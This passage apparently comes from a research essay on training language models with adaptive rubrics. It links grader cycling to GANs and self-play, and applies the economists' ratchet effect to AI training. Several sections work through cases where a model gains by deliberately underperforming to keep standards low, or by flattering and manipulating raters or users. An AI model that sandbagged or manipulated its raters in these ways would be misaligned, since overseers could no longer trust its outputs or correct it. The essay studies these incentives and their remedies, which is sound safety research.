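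A frozen copy of the starting model rejects new criteria that contain factual errors, repeat existing criteria or make unjustified demands. The program then compares each new set of criteria with the others written at the same time, and rewards it for ranking the answers similarly. This discourages a set that ranks the answers backwards, unless the other sets make the same mistake.

Guan and colleagues ran each method three times and used different judges for training and testing, so their evidence is stronger than that for EvoRubrics. With an 8-billion-parameter model, their method averaged 56.28 on five tests of medicine, writing and science. Fixed criteria averaged 52.90, and criteria that changed but came from an untrained writer averaged 53.19. Changing the criteria therefore helped very little unless the writer was also trained. In a blind comparison on 50 medical questions, annotators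 preferred the full method's answers 21 times and the untrained-writer version's answers 14 times, with 15 ties.

No experiment removed the base criteria, so their contribution is unknown. The closest experiment removed the frozen checker. The score on HealthBench fell only from 45.13 to 43.13, still well above the 38.89 for fixed criteria. On LLMEval-Med, another medical test, it fell from 53.75 to 47.81, below the base model's 49.25. As with unanchored EvoRubrics, losing an outside check did more damage on the test that the model hadn't trained for.

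Annotators who examined the saved criteria for 20 medical questions found a likely reason. Without the checker, the share of invalid criteria rose from 12% after the first pass through the training data to 39% after the fourth. With the checker, it rose from 1% to 5%. A frozen checker slows the decline in quality, but some bad criteria get through and remain in use.

An anchor doesn't have to come from people. When Guan and colleagues replaced the model-written base criteria with expert ones, the HealthBench score went from 45.13 to 44.64, which is probably no real difference. Expert criteria did help when nothing else changed during training, raising the score from 38.89 to 41.83.

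*RARE* (2026) describes a more cautious way to change a rubric. It replaces only saturated criteria and keeps the number of criteria and the maximum points for each the same. The program scores the same answers on the new criteria before updating the model, so the replacements take effect immediately.

### How a grader and a learner can go in circles

A grader that adapts to the learner's latest work may stop checking for old faults. DR Tulu's criteria could alternate by accident between rewarding and penalizing detail, but the separation reward can push a rubric writer into this cycle. Once every answer is detailed, rewarding detail no longer separates them, so the writer starts rewarding brevity and the answers get shorter again. Each change looks like progress under the current rubric, but the model ends up where it began. This can happen only when changes to the rubric alter how answers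 rank, not when they shift every score equally.

Image generation provides the clearest evidence of such cycles. In a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), a generator learns to make images that fool a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell real images from the generator's latest attempts. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, tested this on a simple problem whose real data formed eight clusters of points around a circle.

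The generated points bunched in one place. The discriminator learned to score that place low and others higher, including places the points had just left. By training step 3,500, it classified the fakes from step 3,000 as real. The generator could therefore return to its old output and fool the discriminator again, and the points moved around the circle indefinitely.

To see why in an even simpler case, imagine one real point on a line with a single fake to its right. To separate the two, the discriminator only has to learn that points farther left are better. The generator moves the fake left until it overshoots the real point. The discriminator then learns the opposite rule, and the fake swings back. When Thanh-Tung and Tran added one old fake to the discriminator's training data, the swinging nearly stopped. With fakes on both sides, the discriminator had to learn that the best place was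 between them. Similarly, a rubric writer given only long-winded answers might learn that shorter is always better. Adding overly brief answers could teach it what length is right.

The discriminator in these experiments always had real examples to learn from, so an anchor alone doesn't prevent cycling. Giving the anchor more weight does help. On a set of small photographs, Thanh-Tung and Tran made mistakes about real images count ten times as much as mistakes about fakes. This raised a standard measure of the quality and variety of generated images from 2.05 to 3.38, averaged over ten runs.

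Programs that learn games by playing against themselves, called self-play, can have the same problem. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) explains that self-play assumes a player who beats the latest opponent will also beat all the earlier ones. The assumption fails in games like rock-paper-scissors, where a player can switch from rock to paper to scissors, beating the previous choice each time without becoming harder to beat. In the experiments in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020), nearly all the players that trained only against their latest version alternated between beating and losing to their earlier and later versions. Players that trained against all their past versions tended to improve steadily.

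### Keeping old opponents and old examples

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much old opponents help in Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. In each round, a language model repeatedly rewrote programs to find one that could beat earlier winners. The researchers counted cycles in which program A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, and found 77% fewer when new programs faced up to ten previous winners than when they faced only the latest one.

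Cycling didn't prevent progress. Over successive rounds, the winners beat or tied with a growing share of human-written programs not seen in training, even when they had trained against only the latest winner. Programs that trained against one fixed opponent beat or tied with only 28% of human-written programs on average. This supports the curriculum view, because training against changing opponents produced more general skills than training against a fixed one. But Core War has an objective winner, so a program can't succeed by exploiting a grader's mistakes.

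Developers of GANs get a similar benefit by keeping old examples. In *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training* (2016), Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues trained a network to make computer-generated pictures of eyes look real. They warned that a discriminator that sees only the latest pictures can let old flaws return, so they took half of the generated pictures in each training batch from a store of earlier ones. For text, *ColdGANs* (2020) found that discriminators were less accurate on samples from an earlier version of the same generator, and addressed this by replacing just 1% of the discriminator's training examples with older ones. Thanh-Tung and Tran caution that the number of old examples needed to represent past output grows very quickly as the data become more complex.

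These old examples remain useful because their labels, unlike stored ratings, don't go out of date. A generated picture is still fake however much the discriminator improves. For rubric-based training, it would therefore be safer to regrade old answers than to reuse their old scores.

Neither EvoRubrics nor EvoRubric works this way. In EvoRubrics, the separation reward depends only on the four current answers, so a criterion that penalizes a fault earns nothing from it when none of those answers has the fault. The agreement reward can preserve such a criterion, but only if the experts' rubric mentions the fault. EvoRubric saves old criteria, and removing this memory lowered its HealthBench score by about 3 points. But like DR Tulu's program, it can delete a criterion once every answer avoids the fault.

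Neither team reports testing for cycles. EvoRubrics made only one pass through its training data, which may have been too short for cycles to develop. Developers could check by saving answers from early in training and having the final grader score them, much as *ColdGANs* did with its discriminators. If the grader approved answers whose faults it had once caught, the model could learn those faults again.

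## Workers who hold back when good output raises the target

Workers often consider how their output now will affect later targets. If a manager sets each new target from the last result, they may produce less than they could to avoid a harder target later. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. The models in DR Tulu and EvoRubrics learn from each answer's score, and their training doesn't account for how a good answer might make later rubrics harder.

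Holding back output to avoid a higher target was a familiar problem in Soviet planning. Bhaskar explains in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* that a factory that met its target got a higher one in later years, which weakened the manager's reason to produce more. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2010) quote a 1931 account of an American tire plant where workers earned a fixed rate per piece. When they raised their earnings to $12 a day, the company cut the rate. The workers concluded that the company would never pay more than $7 a day, and they were careful to produce no more than $7 worth, though they could have produced more.

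### What an extra unit of output is worth

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modeled a firm that weighs the reward for good results now against more ambitious targets later. A simple version has two rules:

bonus = b × (output − target)

next target = target + L × (output − target)

Here b is the payment for each unit above the target, and L is how far the target moves toward the last output, as a fraction of the gap between them. Pay follows the first rule, r = q − c, multiplied by b, but the standard c now depends on the worker's earlier output.

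Suppose a worker produces one extra unit today and then returns to normal. The worker gains b today, but the next target is higher by L. The target then drifts back, so it is higher by L(1 − L) in the following period, by L(1 − L)² in the one after, and so on. Let d be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of pay received next period. The lost bonuses add up to

b × [dL + d²L(1 − L) + d³L(1 − L)² + …] = b × dL / (1 − d + dL)

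Subtracting this from b gives the total value of the extra unit:

b(1 − d) / (1 − d + dL)

With d = 0.9 and L = 0.5, this is 0.1 / 0.55, or about 18% of b. The table shows the percentage of b that remains for other values.

| Discount factor | L = 0 | L = 0.1 | L = 0.5 | L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| d = 0.5 | 100% | 91% | 67% | 50% |
| d = 0.9 | 100% | 53% | 18% | 10% |

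The extra unit is always worth something, so workers hold back only because making it takes effort. If b is $10 and the target is fixed, a worker gains from making any unit that takes less than $10 worth of effort. If the target moves as in the example, the worker gains only from units that take less than $1.82 worth of effort.

### Food stands, envelopes and schools

Charness and colleagues tested the effect with students who played firms and workers. Each firm rented out a food stand, and the worker kept what the stand earned after paying the fee. Some workers were highly skilled and some weren't, but a firm could see only how much its worker had produced. After a first stage with a low fee, the firm chose a low or high fee for a second stage that counted double. The students played the skilled workers, and computer programs played the others. If the firm treated high output as a sign of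 skill and raised the fee, a skilled worker who then produced as much as possible earned:

| Output in first stage | First-stage earnings | Fee in second stage | Second-stage earnings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 35 | 66 | 34 | 69 |
| Low | 22.5 | 30 | 70 | 92.5 |

The higher fee takes 36 off the worker's second-stage earnings whatever the output, so it is an equal shift and high output is still the best choice in that stage. But the prospect of the higher fee makes low output the better choice in the first stage.

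When the game had only one stage, the workers chose high output 92.9% of the time. When a second stage followed, they chose it only 37.9% of the time in the first stage, then 94.6% of the time in the second. The one-stage games always came first, so the workers may have been more tired in the two-stage games, but tiredness can't explain why output recovered in the second stage. Only 14 people played as workers, each repeatedly, and four of them always chose high output.

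Workers hold back only if they see that their output affects later targets. Charness and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment in which most players revealed their ability even when this would hurt them later, and suggest that the game may have been too complex.

In *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, Cardella and Depew (2016) had students at Texas Tech University stuff envelopes for two 10-minute periods. In one group of 42 people, everyone earned 20 cents per envelope throughout, and average output in the first period was 34.6. In a second group of 45, the researchers announced that anyone who completed more than 29 envelopes in the first period would earn 10 cents per envelope in the second. Average first-period output in this group was 29.4, and 71% of people completed 29 or fewer, compared with 24% in the first group.

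The workers also seem to have got less practice because they held back. In the second period, the group facing a pay cut averaged 39.8 envelopes, compared with 44.6 for the group with steady pay. Lower pay doesn't explain much of this, because a third group whose pay always fell to 10 cents averaged 43.6. Cardella and Depew conclude that people who held back had learned less about doing the job quickly, although some may have just got used to a slower pace. A learning system that held back could also learn less, because training can't reinforce good answers that the system never writes.

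The formula assumes that work continues indefinitely. In the last period there are no future targets to raise, so an extra unit is worth the full b. With one more period left it is worth b(1 − dL), or 55% of b in the example, and with two more it is worth 35% of b. Macartney (2014), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, used this difference in remaining periods to look for the ratchet effect in North Carolina schools. From 1996, the state paid staff a bonus if their school met a target based on its students' earlier test scores. A school that ended at grade five could do well in that grade without raising its own later targets, unlike a school that continued to grade eight.

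After the bonus began, grade-five scores were 4.7 to 5.9% of a standard deviation higher in schools that ended at grade five than in schools with higher grades. The comparison adjusted for earlier differences between the schools and for different trends in other grades. Macartney attributes more than half of the gap to teachers' effort and the rest to principals moving teachers between grades. Because Macartney inferred effort from test scores, this is weaker evidence of deliberate holding back than the experiments provide, but it comes from real jobs.

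### When a trained system would hold back

Developers usually train a language model on the rating of each answer. The standard in the next round of ratings isn't part of that reward, so d is 0 from one round to the next. The formula then gives b(1 − 0) / (1 − 0 + 0) = b, so a better answer keeps its full value however quickly the standard rises. The model will later receive lower ratings, but they won't count against the earlier good answer in training.

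When a reward spans several rounds, the standard is no longer a baseline that cancels out, because it depends on the assistant's earlier actions. For example, an assistant might be trained to maximize the sum of one user's daily ratings, where the user expects more after every good answer. With d = 0.9 and L = 0.5, improving today's answer adds to that sum only 18% of what it adds to today's rating.

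Even so, the assistant would gain by improving. A model doesn't get tired, so holding back would be worthwhile only if something else offset that gain, such as a penalty for long answers.

With yes/no ratings, however, one very good answer can leave the model with fewer passes overall. Suppose a model normally writes answers of quality 6 but can occasionally write a 10. The standard starts at 5 and moves halfway toward each new answer. If the model always writes 6s, the standard rises toward 6 without reaching it, and every answer passes. If its first answer is a 10 and the rest are 6s, the 10 passes, but the standard jumps to 7.5. It then falls back toward 6 without reaching it, so every later answer fails. If later ratings count toward the model's reward, it would do better never to write the 10.

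### Learners that count the future by accident

Setting d to 0 doesn't guarantee that a learner will ignore the future. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point but raises the next one by a full point, so a program with d = 0 should never cooperate. Cooperating resembles holding back, which also gives up some reward now for more later.

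Ordinary policy-gradient learners almost always refused, as expected. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners at once and repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still had d = 0, but large populations often learned to cooperate. Learners that had cooperated earlier were collecting the benefits, so selection tended to copy them.

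One method, Q-learning, learned to cooperate even without this selection. It estimates how much reward each action brings, and it cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The program's input didn't include its previous move, and it rarely changed its behavior, so most of the rewards it received for either choice came just after it had made that same choice. This made its reward estimates for cooperating and refusing about equal.

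A developer could create similar selection pressure by training several versions of a model, each with its own raters, and keeping the versions rated highest after several rounds. A version that had kept its raters' expectations low might get the highest ratings. This is an inference, because Krueger and colleagues' experiments didn't include raters.

The paper proposes a remedy, *context swapping*, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's sacrifice benefits another. In the simple tests, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection. It didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had made predictions more accurate but also changed users' interests faster.

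In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied the broader problem of people whose judgments change, partly because of what an AI does. A rising standard is one such change. Their evidence consists of mathematical arguments and invented scenarios. In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who dislikes them. The first showing earns −100 but changes his views, so each later one earns +100. The AI gains by influencing him only if it counts rewards over at least three steps.

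A short horizon isn't always safer. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI chooses clickbait if it counts only the immediate reward, but not if it looks further ahead, because clickbait raises a user's engagement now and reduces their trust later. The researchers also warn that RLHF can reward a language model for persuading annotators to choose its current answer, for instance by flattering them or hiding information. A model with d = 0 has no reason to keep future standards low, but it can still gain by influencing its next rating.

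"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight possible goals for an AI whose users' preferences change. Every goal either risks encouraging the AI to influence users in unwanted ways or is so cautious that the AI would often do nothing.

Neither paper tested a rater who becomes stricter as the outputs improve. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) is more relevant to holding back because it concerns models that strategically change what they try during training to influence what they learn. Experiments have shown people holding back when good output raises the target, but these three works don't show a trained system doing so in response to rising ratings.

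### Breaking the link between output and target

The most direct remedy is to commit to targets in advance, which makes L zero. The targets can still rise, as long as the increases don't depend on the worker's results. Employers find this commitment hard to keep. Cardella and Depew note that a company can get around such a promise by moving workers to new jobs with lower rates. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, studied planners who can't commit to how they will revise targets. They may have to pay more for output than would otherwise be best. In the example above, restoring the original incentive would take a bonus 5.5 times as large.

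Committing to a standard in advance is easier in AI training, because a developer can write a fixed rubric or timetable into the program. But the standard then can't adapt if the model improves faster or slower than expected. Committing is harder with human raters, whose cutoffs can move even when they try to be consistent.

Workers also have less influence over a target based on other people's results. If the target moves toward the average output of seven workers, each worker's output has only a seventh of the effect. An extra unit then costs that worker about 12% of b in later bonuses instead of 82%, so its net value is about 88% of b instead of 18%. But if all seven hold back together, they keep the target down as effectively as a single worker who holds back under an individual target.

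In one version of an experiment by Cardella and Depew, everyone's pay fell only if at least four of the seven people in a group completed more than 29 envelopes. Average output was 33.5 envelopes, not reliably different from the 34.6 under steady pay. When the groups could talk for three minutes beforehand, 53% of people stopped at 29 or fewer, and average output fell to 31.7.

Group-relative scoring in GRPO resembles a target based on peers' output, but the same model writes all the answers in a group. If its reward spanned several rounds, the model could learn to hold back on every answer, as if workers had agreed to limit their output, because a change in its policy affects all the answers. Comparing the model with separately trained models would be closer to the economists' remedy, provided those models didn't also learn to hold back.

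Competition between employers reduced holding back even more in Charness and colleagues' experiment. When each worker could choose between two firms, skilled workers chose high output in the first stage all 180 times. Firms that had seen high output usually kept the fee low, since the worker could otherwise go to the other firm. Such competition has no obvious counterpart in AI training, because a model can't switch to a more lenient rater.

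When there were two workers for every firm instead, skilled workers chose high output 88.4% of the time, even though firms nearly always raised the fee afterwards. A worker who held back might not be rehired and so never benefit from the lower fee. Economists have also proposed moving employees between jobs, so that good work doesn't lead to a harder target for the same person. Developers could similarly rotate raters, but this would help only if the new raters didn't base their standards on the model's earlier answers.
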